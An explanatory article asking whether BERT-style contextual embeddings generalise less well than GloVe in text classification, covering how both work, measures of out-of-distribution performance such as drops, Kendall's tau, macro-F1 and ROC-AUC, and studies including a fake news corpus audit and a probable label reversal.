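# Do contextual embeddings such as BERT generalise less well than GloVe in text classification?

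## How GloVe and BERT turn text into input for a classifier

Text classification assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "spam" to an email or "negative" to a film review. A classifier computes with numbers, so the words must first be turned into vectors (lists of numbers). Most practitioners do this with a model that other people have trained on a large body of unlabelled text. A static embedding such as GloVe gives each word the same vector in every sentence. A contextual embedding such as BERT computes each word's vector from the whole sentence around it. BERT usually scores higher when training and test data come from the same source, and the question here is whether it keeps that lead when they come from different sources.

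Whether BERT generalises less well than GloVe matters when choosing a classifier, because benchmark test data usually comes from the same source as the training data, while the classifier will be used on next year's posts or another shop's reviews. BERT's lead on benchmarks also varies. Arora, May and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Embeddings*, found GloVe often within 5 to 10 percentage points of BERT. In one comparison in *Visibility Graph Representations of Word Embeddings for Text Classification* (2026), BERT scores 90.91% and GloVe 80.90%, but fastText, another static embedding, is only two points behind BERT. BERT also needs more computing power to run. A ten-point lead probably justifies that, but a one-point lead on the text the classifier will actually handle may not, and if GloVe does better on that text, the benchmark score was misleading.

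### GloVe: a fixed vector for each word

To build GloVe (Global Vectors), Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) first lowercased a large corpus, kept the 400,000 most frequent words and counted how often each pair of words appeared within ten words of each other. A pair $d$ words apart adds $1/d$ to its count, so adjacent words add 1 and words ten places apart add 0.1. These counts form a table $X$, whose entry $X_{ij}$ is the weighted count of word $j$ near word $i$.

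These counts carry meaning mostly through their ratios. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is about 12 times as likely near "steam" as near "ice". "Water" goes with both and "fashion" with neither, and their ratios are close to 1. Pennington and colleagues wanted vectors whose differences reproduce such ratios. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so it is enough to make the dot product of two words' vectors (multiply entry by entry, then add up) match the logarithm of their count, give or take a constant for each word. Training looks for the vectors that minimise

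$$J = \sum_{i,j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\,\bigl(w_i^{\top}\tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j - \log X_{ij}\bigr)^2$$

Here $V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary, $w_i$ is the vector for word $i$, and $\tilde{w}_j$ is a separate vector for word $j$ in its role as a neighbour. The constants $b_i$ and $\tilde{b}_j$ account for each word's overall frequency. The bracket is the error on one log count, and $f(X_{ij})$ is the weight given to that error. For counts below 100, $f(x) = (x/100)^{3/4}$, and for higher counts the weight is 1. A pair with a count of 1 gets a weight of about 0.03, because rare pairs are noisy. A pair with a count of zero gets no weight, which avoids the logarithm of zero and excludes 75 to 95% of the table. The power 3/4 was chosen empirically because it worked a little better than 1.

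After training, GloVe adds the two vectors for each word, $w_i + \tilde{w}_i$, to get the word's embedding. The user downloads a lookup table with 400,000 rows and, typically, 300 columns. A word without a row has no vector. Partly because the 2014 vectors have none for "covid", Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained replacements on newer text.

A classifier needs one input for a whole text, but GloVe's table gives one vector per word. The simplest solution is to average the vectors. This ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same representation. Even so, *SwiftEmbed* (2025) describes an earlier system built this way as "surprisingly competitive" in text classification, presumably because a few words are often enough to determine the label. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, instead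 put a convolutional network on top of pretrained word vectors. Such a network slides small filters along the text and passes on their strongest responses. Each filter responds to a pattern in a few neighbouring words, such as "not very good". A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the text word by word and updates a summary vector at each step. Both networks are sensitive to word order, so a classifier built on GloVe can still use context, even though each word's input vector is the same in every context.

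*Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (Dukić, 2025) illustrates the difference with the sentences "He lies in bed" and "He lies to her". GloVe has one row for "lies", which blends resting and deceiving in the proportion found in the corpus. An LSTM on top can learn that "lies to" differs from "lies in", but it has to learn this from the labelled examples, which may number only a few thousand.

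### BERT: a vector computed from the whole text

BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, produces a different vector for "lies" in each of the two sentences, even before it is trained on labelled examples. It first splits the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Common words are single pieces, and rarer ones are split, such as "flightless" into "flight" and "less". A new word like "covid" therefore gets some input vectors, though familiar pieces are a poor substitute for training text that contains the word. BERT then puts a special classification token in front of the text. Each piece gets a starting vector from a lookup table, and the model adds one vector for the piece's position and another for whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of the input. These input vectors are still more or less static embeddings.

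Context enters through self-attention, an operation that mixes each piece's vector with those of the other pieces. Take "lies" in "He lies to her". For every piece, the model multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query for "lies" with the key for "her" is a score for how much "her" should count. A function called softmax turns the scores for all pieces into positive weights that sum to 1, and the new vector for "lies" is the sum of the values under those weights. For all pieces at once:

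$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values ($V$ is no longer the vocabulary size), and $d_k$ is the length of a key. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original models, has twelve layers, each of which runs twelve such operations in parallel, and uses vectors of 768 numbers. It has 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

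Devlin and colleagues trained BERT's parameters with a fill-in-the-blank exercise on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random and trained the model to predict them from the text on both sides. In "my dog is hairy", for example, the model might have to predict "hairy". They replaced 80% of the chosen pieces with a mask token and 10% with a random piece, and left 10% unchanged, because the mask token never appears when people later use the model. They also trained BERT to judge whether one passage really followed another. This second exercise seems to matter little for classifying single sentences, since removing it lowered accuracy on SST-2, a film-review sentiment task, only from 92.7% to 92.6%.

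A word's BERT vector changes considerably from one sentence to the next. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that on average a single static vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's contextual vectors, in every layer of BERT and of two other models. The effect on a classifier may still be small, since much of this variation may have nothing to do with the label.

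### Frozen use and fine-tuning

To classify a text with BERT, Devlin and colleagues multiply the final vector of the classification token by a new weight matrix with one row per label, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. With two labels, this matrix holds 1,536 weights, the only ones that are not pretrained. Fine-tuning adjusts these weights and all 110 million pretrained ones together, usually in two to four passes over the labelled data. In frozen use, the pretrained weights stay fixed and training adjusts only the classifier.

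The original BERT paper compares fine-tuned and frozen BERT-base on named entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organisations in news text). It reports F1, a combined measure of missed and false detections. Fine-tuned BERT-base scored 96.4 on the development data. Frozen BERT-base, with an LSTM reading its last four layers, scored 96.1. The same LSTM scored 91.0 when it read BERT's starting vectors, before any self-attention. On this task, freezing the pretrained weights therefore lowered F1 by only 0.3 points, while the layers that bring in context added about five points, even though the LSTM could also use context.

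This will not hold everywhere. In *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019) found that whether freezing or fine-tuning works better depends on how similar the pretraining task is to the target task. An experiment that freezes BERT and uses only the classification token's vector also puts BERT at a disadvantage because, as Devlin and colleagues warn, that vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

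Static embeddings can also be either kept fixed or tuned to the task. Kim tried word vectors both ways, and *Pre-trained Models for Natural Language Processing* (2020) lists GloVe under both uses. Tuning changes only the vectors of words in the training set. This is a drawback on new data, because a word that first appears in the test data keeps its old vector, while the classifier has adapted to the tuned ones.

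### What "data from elsewhere" can mean

Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same dataset as the training data, typically as a random held-out sample, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different dataset. The training dataset is called the source and the OOD test dataset the target. "Domain shift" means any difference between the two, and it includes at least three kinds that affect a classifier differently. Below, $x$ is a text and $y$ is its label.

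A shift of topic or style changes which texts occur, $p(x)$, but not the right label for any given text, $p(y \mid x)$. This is called covariate shift, and going from film reviews to reviews of kitchen appliances is roughly an example. A good embedding can help most in this case, because a word that never occurred in the source dataset may have a vector close to that of a word that did.

Label frequencies, $p(y)$, can also change while the distribution of texts within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If half of all posts are abusive, 90% of its flags are correct, but if only 5% are abusive, about a third of its flags are correct. Some scores, such as precision, will therefore fall steeply even though neither the embedding nor the classifier has become worse.

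The third possibility is a change in the labelling rules, $p(y \mid x)$, so that the same text has a different correct label. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Often the rules differ because two teams of annotators had different instructions. No embedding can fix this, because a classifier that has learned the source rules perfectly will still be wrong on target texts whose correct label has changed. The rules can also be hard to find out. RVL-CDIP, a widely used collection of scanned documents, came without published definitions of its categories. Later researchers used receipts and business cards as examples of documents outside its label set, although, according to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), the "budget" category contains receipts and the "resume" category contains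 business cards.

The term "label shift" has two meanings. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses it for a change in labelling rules, while *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) use it for a change in label frequency. It is safer to describe the change in plain words than to use the term.

Two real datasets usually differ in all of these ways at once, and the combination of differences probably matters more than the label "OOD". *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports two tests of classifiers that separate human from machine writing. Training on nine of the ten domains in one benchmark and testing on the tenth lowered performance substantially, and moving to a different benchmark lowered it much more. The classifier's confidence did not reflect the drop in the held-out domains,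 where 99.4% of its predictions had a probability within 0.05 of 0 or 1.

### Four differences at once

Replacing GloVe with BERT usually changes four things at once, so a change in the out-of-distribution (OOD) score may not be due to context alone.

| | GloVe in its usual form | BERT-base in its usual form |
|---|---|---|
| Use of context | None in the vectors; the classifier on top may add some | Every vector depends on the whole text |
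| Pretraining text | 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and news; other versions use tweets or web pages | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia |
| Number of parameters | 120 million in the table, of which a 20-word text uses at most 6,000 | 110 million, of which more than 80 million act on every text |
| Pretrained weights while the classifier trains | Usually frozen | Usually fine-tuned |

BERT often had less pretraining text than GloVe, and this difference is easy to overlook, partly because people assume BERT had more. Carlson and colleagues list 2014 GloVe versions trained on 27 billion tokens of Twitter and 840 billion of web text. For classifying tweets, the Twitter version has an advantage over the original BERT that comes from its pretraining text, not from whether the vectors are static or contextual. Carlson and colleagues also show the effect of pretraining text alone. They trained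 two sets of 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, one on Wikipedia and news and the other on a broader mix of mostly web pages and Reddit posts, and tested both on named entity recognition. When the training and test data came from the same 2003 news collection, the Wikipedia-and-news vectors scored higher, 90.72 to 90.05 F1. On a modernised version of the test set, they scored lower, 84.06 to 85.14. The margins are small and the task is not text classification, but the ranking reversed between old and new data even though both sets of vectors used the same static method.

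GloVe and BERT take up about the same space on disk. Arora and colleagues put a standard GloVe table at 480 MB and BERT-base at 440 MB. However, BERT uses much more of the model to process each text. GloVe only looks up a few rows, which takes almost no time, whereas BERT runs all its layers, which takes roughly 10 milliseconds on a graphics processor. More layers improve accuracy, at least in-distribution. When Devlin and colleagues varied only the number of layers, accuracy on SST-2 rose from 88.4% with three layers to 92.9% with twelve.

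Whether training updates the pretrained weights may matter most for performance on new data. Fine-tuning can adjust over a hundred million weights to fit the source dataset, including any shortcuts in it, which are features that predict the label in that dataset but not in the task at large. If both models stay frozen, the comparison is between their embeddings. Comparing frozen GloVe with fine-tuned BERT instead tests two whole training procedures, which may well be what a practitioner needs, but it cannot show much about the effect of context.

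Newer static embeddings make it possible to separate some of these differences. Model2Vec, which *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) describes, runs each vocabulary word through a BERT-like encoder on its own and uses the resulting vectors as the starting point for its lookup table. *StaRSE* (2026) outlines another method, which encodes many occurrences of a word in their sentences and averages the vectors. Either way, the table draws on a contextual model's pretraining but gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Comparing such a table with its frozen parent model would come closer to isolating the effect of context than comparing GloVe with BERT. However, the table also lacks the parent's layers, so size and context would still change together.

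## Ways to measure how well a classifier generalises

The claim that BERT generalises less well than GloVe could mean that BERT scores lower on OOD data, loses more points between the source and the target dataset, loses a larger share of its score, or leads GloVe in-distribution but trails it OOD. For a given pair of models, some of these can be true while others are false. Suppose two classifiers sort reviews into positive and negative, with equal numbers of each, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. The BERT classifier scores 92% in-distribution and 80% OOD, and the GloVe classifier scores 80% and 71%. Below, $I$ is the in-distribution score, $O$ the OOD score and $c$ the score from guessing.

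| Measure | Formula | BERT | GloVe | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD score | $O$ | 80% | 71% | BERT |
| Drop | $I - O$ | 12 points | 9 points | GloVe |
| Relative drop | $(I - O)/I$ | 13.0% | 11.3% | GloVe |
| Relative drop above chance | $(I - O)/(I - c)$ | 28.6% | 30.0% | BERT |

A weak model can have a small drop because its accuracy was low to begin with. A useless classifier that flips a coin scores 50% on both datasets, so its drop is zero. The relative drop corrects for this only partly, because $I$ includes the 50 points that guessing would give. If those points are subtracted, BERT's relative drop is slightly smaller than GloVe's. Comparing error rates instead favours GloVe, because BERT's error rate rises from 8% to 20%, a factor of 2.5, while GloVe's rises from 20% to 29%, a factor of 1.45.

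The OOD score matters most when choosing a classifier, because a model whose score drops only slightly can still have a low OOD score. The drop is more useful for judging how much a benchmark score overstated the model's performance on other data.

### Comparing whole rankings

With two models, a rank reversal is easy to see. With more, Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$, measures how well the in-distribution ranking matches the OOD ranking. For every pair of models, one checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. If $C$ pairs keep their order, $D$ pairs reverse it, and there are $n$ models without ties,

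$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are exactly opposite. Suppose the in-distribution order is BERT-large, BERT-base, GloVe with an LSTM, and averaged GloVe, which makes six pairs of models. If only BERT-large and BERT-base swap places on the target dataset, five pairs keep their order and one reverses, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. If averaged GloVe instead moves from last to first, the three pairs that contain it reverse, and $\tau = (3-3)/6 = 0$.

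Kendall's $\tau$ ignores how far apart the models' scores are, so swapping two models a tenth of a point apart counts as much as swapping two that are ten points apart. It also gives a swap at the top the same weight as one at the bottom, even though only the swap at the top changes which model is chosen. With only four models it is weak evidence, because a random ordering reaches 0.67 or more one time in six.

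### Hard targets and poor transfer

A model may score lower on the target dataset because it learned the wrong things from the source, or just because the target is harder. The drop cannot distinguish these. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, therefore compare the transferred model with one trained on the target data. They use three scores: $SS$ for training and testing on the source, $TT$ for training and testing on the target, and $ST$ for training on the source and testing on the target. Then

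$$\text{source drop} = SS - ST, \qquad \text{target drop} = TT - ST$$

The source drop is the ordinary drop. It equals the target drop plus $SS - TT$, which roughly measures how much harder the target is than the source.

In their example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on each of two target domains, B and C, so both source drops are 15 points. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, so the target drop there is only 5 points, and the other 10 reflect a harder domain. A model trained on C scores 70 on C, 5 points below the transferred model, so there is no sign of poor transfer. The source drop can also conceal a loss. If the model trained on C scores 85 on A, it does 15 points better than on C but 5 points worse than the model trained on A.

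Calderon and colleagues measured both drops across more than 14,000 domain shifts, using 21 models and seven tasks. For fine-tuned models on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), $SS - TT$ accounted for 83% of the variation in source drop but only 6% of the variation in target drop. A large source drop on that task therefore mostly reflects a hard target. On sentiment analysis, which is closer to the question here, the figures were 34% and 8%, and the worst target drop was larger than the worst source drop (17.1 points against 13.2, averaged across models). Hard targets therefore explain only part of the drops on this task.

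A weak model can also have a small target drop, since a classifier that flips a coin has a target drop of zero. In the same study, Orca-7b, a language model given four labelled examples in its prompt, lost 1.7 points on sentiment analysis when the examples came from another domain, while the best fine-tuned model lost 3.8. But Orca-7b's OOD score was 79.2, compared with 91.7 for the fine-tuned model.

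When two models have the same in-distribution score, all these measures agree on which generalises better for a given pair of datasets, which makes comparison simplest. Calderon and colleagues came close to such a tie when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a successor of BERT, with and without freezing its lookup table of word-piece vectors. On sentiment analysis, the average in-distribution score was 95.13 either way, but freezing raised the average OOD score from 91.67 to 92.17 and reduced the worst source drop from 14.2 to 10.0 points. This fits the concern that fine-tuning changes only the vectors of words in the training set, although the average gain is small.

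Target drop is hard to measure mainly because it requires labelled training data from the target. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts, also argued for measuring in-distribution performance on target data, but none of its datasets had as many labelled target examples as source examples, which a fair comparison would have needed. Where feasible, *WILDS* trained models on a mixture of source and target data and tested them on the target. For some datasets it used a different comparison. Its 36-point gap for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on online comments is the difference between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup, so it is not comparable to a drop between two datasets.

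### Macro-F1 and weighted F1

All of these formulas start from a score, and the choice of score can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 70 of 1,000 posts are hateful. Model A flags nothing, while Model B flags 180 posts, 50 of them hateful and 130 false alarms. Accuracy is 93% for A and 85% for B, although A is useless as a filter.

F1 combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful posts that the model flags). For class $i$,

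$$F1_i = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}_i}{\text{predicted}_i + \text{actual}_i}$$

where the three terms count the posts that the model correctly puts in class $i$, all the posts it puts there, and all the posts that belong there. Macro-F1 is the plain average over classes. Weighted F1 weights each class by its share of the data.

| | F1, hateful | F1, other | Macro-F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
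| Model A | 0 | 1,860/1,930 = 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 100/250 = 0.40 | 1,600/1,750 = 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

Model A wins on weighted F1 because the hateful class contributes only 7% of that score. This matters in cross-dataset tests of hate speech classifiers, where the hateful class is often small. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) compares weighted F1 with accuracy and finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1. Opitz also examined 42 overview papers from SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, and found that only about 11% gave a sensible argument for their metric. The choice of metric can change which system wins, as in a 2017 competition on the sentiment of tweets, where the system with the highest accuracy came fifth because the organisers ranked by macro recall, the unweighted average of recall across classes.

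Macro-F1 is better for measuring how well a model finds rare classes, but it still depends on how rare they are. If half of the 1,000 posts were hateful, and Model B still caught 71% of them and wrongly flagged 14% of the rest, its macro-F1 would be 0.79 instead of 0.66. Macro-F1 would therefore drop 13 points from the balanced dataset to the original one even though the model's error rate on each class stayed the same, while macro recall would be 0.79 on both.

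A second formula, also called macro-F1, averages precision and recall over the classes first and then combines the averages. It gives Model B a score of 0.70. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that the two formulas can rank classifiers differently. It recommends the average of per-class F1 scores, because the second formula can score classifiers too highly when they are heavily biased towards one class.

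### Measures that do not need a threshold

A classifier usually produces a probability, and a threshold, often 0.5, turns it into a label. A threshold that works on the source may be wrong on the target even if the model still ranks hateful posts above other posts. Two common measures depend only on this ranking.

The area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give 0.5. Average precision instead goes down the ranked list and weights the precision at each threshold by the gain in recall since the last one. The formula in scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a widely used implementation, amounts to

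$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_k P_k\,(R_k - R_{k-1})$$

with precision $P_k$ and recall $R_k$ measured at the $k$-th threshold. Take five posts, two of them hateful, which a model ranks first and fourth. Precision is 1 at the first hateful post and 2/4 at the other, and each adds half of the recall, so average precision is 0.75. The ROC-AUC is 4/6, or 0.67, because four of the six pairs of a hateful and a harmless post are in the right order.

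Duplicating each harmless post leaves the ROC-AUC at 0.67 but lowers precision at the lower hateful post to 2/6 and average precision to 0.67. Average precision therefore depends on class frequency, although it does not depend on a threshold. For a random classifier, it equals the share of positives, as *Metrics reloaded* (2022) points out. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows that a change in class frequency can even reverse the order of two classifiers, both on F1 and on the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision summarises.

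ROC-AUC avoids this problem but can be high even when precision is poor. One simulation in *Metrics reloaded* has an ROC-AUC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32, because positives are rare and false alarms outnumber them. Many practitioners therefore prefer average precision for rare classes, though *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes that it is always better. If two datasets have different class frequencies, ROC-AUC is the safer measure of whether a model ranks examples less well on one than on the other.

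F1 can also be put on an equal footing. If a model catches a share $r$ of the positives and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the negatives, its F1 for the positive class at any class frequency $\pi$ is

$$F1(\pi) = \frac{2r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi) + \pi}$$

This follows from the formula for precision that Brabec and colleagues use. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes a similar correction, which computes precision as if every test set had the same reference class ratio.

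### An audit of a fake news corpus

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, September 2026) applied several of these measures to the same models. It studied a popular corpus of 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on this corpus. It is easy for reasons unrelated to truth. The subject field alone identifies every fake article, because real and fake articles share no subject labels. After Verma removed that field, the Reuters tag and duplicate articles, a simple classifier still reached an F1 of 0.98, apparently by recognising the publishers' house style.

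Verma then compared a linear classifier on counts of words and word pairs with a fine-tuned DistilBERT. The audit included no GloVe model, so it compares a contextual model with a simpler one, not with GloVe. Both models used the same training and test articles, split first at random and then so that training and test articles had different subject labels. Fake articles made up 46.1% of the random test set but only 11.9% of the new-topic one, so a fall in F1 could come from the change in class frequency, a badly placed threshold or a reduced ability to tell the classes apart. To separate these causes, Verma also computed F1 at the best possible threshold, and F1 after discarding real articles until fake ones again made up 46.1%.

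| | Linear, random split | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, random split | DistilBERT, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, default threshold | 0.991 | 0.807 | 0.999 | 0.259 |
| F1, best threshold | 0.992 | 0.889 | 1.000 | 0.802 |
| F1, matched class frequency | 0.991 | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.689 |
| Average precision | 1.000 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.871 |
| ROC-AUC | 1.000 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.965 |

The linear model's F1 fell by 18 points, but matching the class frequency recovered most of the loss. DistilBERT's F1 fell to 0.26, largely because of a poor threshold. It flagged nearly every fake article but also about 77% of the real ones. A better threshold would have raised its F1 to 0.80, but finding one takes labelled target data, which a practitioner may not have. The problem did not show up in validation data from the training topics, where DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995.

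Average precision depends on class frequency, and even a random classifier's would fall from 0.461 to 0.119 between Verma's two test sets. Verma is therefore not quite right to treat the falls in average precision, 5.2 points for the linear model and 12.9 for DistilBERT, as purely a loss of discrimination. ROC-AUC, which does not depend on class frequency, fell by only 1.2 points for the linear model and 3.5 for DistilBERT. The comparison between the models still holds, because both were tested on the same data and DistilBERT did worse on every measure. Verma also trained DistilBERT with five different seeds, and its best average precision on new topics was 0.923, still below the linear model's 0.948. Verma did not train a model on the new topics alone, so the target drop is unknown.

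The ranking also depended on the kind of shift between training and test data. When Verma trained on older articles and tested on newer ones, DistilBERT stayed ahead, with an F1 of 0.992 against 0.977. On LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements, DistilBERT had the highest ROC-AUC, but only 0.57 against the linear model's 0.56. Both models were less accurate there than labelling every statement true, which gives 56% accuracy.

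## Experiments that change the embedding and keep the classifier

Verma's audit compared a fine-tuned DistilBERT with a linear classifier on word counts, so the two models differed in input, architecture and training. Training the same kind of classifier on each embedding, with the embeddings frozen, gives a more controlled comparison. Fine-tuning then cannot cause a difference in scores, although GloVe and BERT still differ in pretraining text and size as well as in their use of context.

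### Frozen embeddings on data from one source

Arora and colleagues used this design to compare BERT-base, GloVe and random vectors on in-distribution data. The random vectors give each word its own arbitrary list of 800 numbers, so a classifier can tell words apart but has to learn everything about their meaning from the labelled examples. For six sentence classification tasks, they used Kim's convolutional network as the classifier and tuned its learning rate separately for each embedding.

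| Dataset | Task | BERT accuracy | GloVe behind by | Random vectors behind by | Smallest share of training data with which BERT still beat GloVe trained on all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPQA | Opinion in short phrases | 89.6% | 0.9 | 4.7 | All |
| SUBJ | Subjective or objective | 97.7% | 3.3 | 8.7 | 1/16 |
| CR | Customer reviews | 88.5% | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1/4 |
| TREC | Type of question | 95.8% | 6.0 | 10.3 | 1/4 |
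| SST | Film reviews | 91.6% | 6.4 | 11.2 | 1/64 |
| MR | Film reviews | 85.9% | 6.9 | 13.4 | 1/16 |

GloVe scored lower than BERT on every dataset. The gap was less than a point on MPQA, presumably because MPQA consists of short phrases, whose sentiment often depends on a single word. On SST, a dataset of film reviews, BERT trained on 1/64 of the labelled examples still beat GloVe trained on all of them.

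The gap also depends on the classifier, so a comparison under one classifier may not hold under another. Arora and colleagues repeated their SST test with a two-layer LSTM in place of the convolutional network. BERT's accuracy hardly changed, at 91.3%, but GloVe's fell from 85.2% to 78.5%, which doubled the gap to 12.8 points. The two versions of the dataset may have been prepared differently, so the classifier may not explain all of the increase.

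GloVe and random vectors improved quickly with more labelled data. On proprietary tasks at a large technology company, where labels were plentiful, both kinds of vector matched or slightly beat contextual embeddings, though Arora and colleagues offer this only as an anecdote. They explain the effect with a simplified model in which each word has a true score, such as how positive it is, and words with similar embeddings tend to have similar scores. A matrix $K$ holds the similarity of every pair of words. The labelled data supply $m$ noisy measurements of every word's score, with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and average $\bar{y}$. The best estimate of the scores is then

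$$\hat{y} = K\left(K + \frac{\sigma^2}{m} I\right)^{-1}\bar{y}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. As $m$ grows, $\sigma^2/m$ goes to zero, $K$ cancels against its own inverse, and the estimate becomes $\bar{y}$ whatever the embeddings were. With enough labelled data, even random vectors catch up.

However, this works only for words that occur in the labelled data. For a word $u$ that does not, the same kind of model gives, even with unlimited data on the set $O$ of words that do,

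$$\hat{y}_u = K_{u,O}\,K_{O,O}^{-1}\,\bar{y}_O$$

The similarities do not cancel here, so the quality of the embedding still matters. More labelled source data could therefore close the gap in-distribution but leave it open on a target dataset with new vocabulary.

*Go Simple and Pre-Train on Domain-Specific Corpora* (Edwards, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) seems to find the opposite effect of training-set size. It compares BERT with fastText, used as a linear classifier on averaged word vectors. BERT did better on standard datasets with large training sets. With small training sets, fastText did as well or better if its word vectors were trained on text from the same domain, even when BERT had also had extra pretraining on such text. The two results do not directly conflict, because Edwards and colleagues changed the classifier along with the embedding. A simple classifier may have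 an advantage with few training examples, whichever embedding it uses.

### Complex, ambiguous and unseen language

Arora and colleagues also examined which sentences benefit from BERT. They measured three properties of each sentence. Complexity is the average distance between grammatically linked words. Ambiguity is high when the words, taken together, occur about equally often in positive and negative training sentences. The third is the share of words missing from the labelled training data. They split each validation set at the median of each property and compared BERT's lead over GloVe in the two halves. They included named entity recognition as a seventh task, with similar measures for single words and names.

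BERT's lead over GloVe was larger in the more complex half on five of the seven tasks, and in the more ambiguous half on six. On SST, it was larger by 7.8 and 6.0 points respectively. In the half with more unseen words, BERT's lead over GloVe was larger on only two tasks, and on SST it was 2.8 points smaller. BERT's lead over random vectors was larger in that half on all seven tasks. Pretraining therefore helped with unseen words, but GloVe's pretraining seems to have helped about as much as BERT's.

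If this held under domain shift, BERT would gain most on target domains with more complicated or ambiguous language, and little on those that differ mainly in vocabulary. But all these sentences came from the same source as the training data, so even the unseen words appeared in familiar contexts.

### Fake news datasets and a probable labelling error

Hoy and Koulouri, in *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models* (2022), took the design out of distribution. They used four datasets of political news, largely about the 2016 US election, and trained classifiers to separate fake articles from real ones. The static embedding was word2vec, which, like GloVe, learns one vector per word from the words that occur around it. The contextual embedding was frozen BERT-base. Two kinds of word counts and a set of 34 style measures, such as sentence length and punctuation, completed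 the list of features. Hoy and Koulouri trained the same six types of classifier on each set of features and tested every trained classifier on the three datasets it had not seen. These are the average accuracies over all features and classifiers:

| Training dataset | Articles | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT, the corpus that Verma later audited | 44,898 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
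| Kaggle Fake or Real | 6,060 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Kaggle competition | 20,800 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| FakeNewsNet | 422 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

In-distribution, BERT led word2vec by 1 to 3 points on each dataset, averaged over the six classifiers. Across datasets, Hoy and Koulouri found no word representation that generalised better than the others. However, the labels of the Kaggle competition dataset were probably reversed, so the cross-dataset result is weak evidence that context doesn't help on new data.

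The first sign is the accuracy of 0.36, far below the 0.5 or so that guessing would give on most of these data. A classifier that scores this low has learned a real pattern but with the labels reversed. Hoy and Koulouri write that in the competition data 0 means fake and 1 means true. The GitHub project page *fake news*, which repeats the data description from Kaggle, the competition's host, gives the opposite coding, with 1 for unreliable and 0 for reliable.

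The vocabulary also suggests that the labels in the competition data are reversed. Hoy and Koulouri listed the most influential words for each class using LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributes to a classifier's prediction. In the competition data, the "fake" list contains "Mr", "Ms", "percent" and "York", which fit the house style of the *New York Times* better than that of a fake news site. Seven of the 14 words on the "real" list, including "Hillary", "October" and "FBI", are also on the "fake" list for the Kaggle Fake or Real dataset. Hoy and Koulouri inferred from this that the classifiers had learned topics peculiar to each dataset. They also noted that "Breitbart" is on the competition data's "fake" list, and that some people accuse that site of spreading misinformation. "Breitbart" is consistent with the labels as they coded them, but reversed labels are a simpler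 explanation for the other words.

Reversing the labels of a two-class dataset turns an accuracy of $a$ into $1-a$. The classifiers trained on the competition data would therefore have a true average of 0.64 on the other datasets, not 0.36. For classifiers trained on ISOT or Fake or Real, only one of the three target datasets is affected. If their true accuracy on it is $a$, and the three targets count equally, the corrected average is

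$$0.52 + \frac{2a - 1}{3}$$

For example, with $a = 0.64$, this is 0.61. The drops would then be roughly 25 to 35 points, still large but well below the "around 50%" in the paper's abstract. In their later work, Hoy and Koulouri put the 2022 drop at about 30%, which fits the corrected figures.

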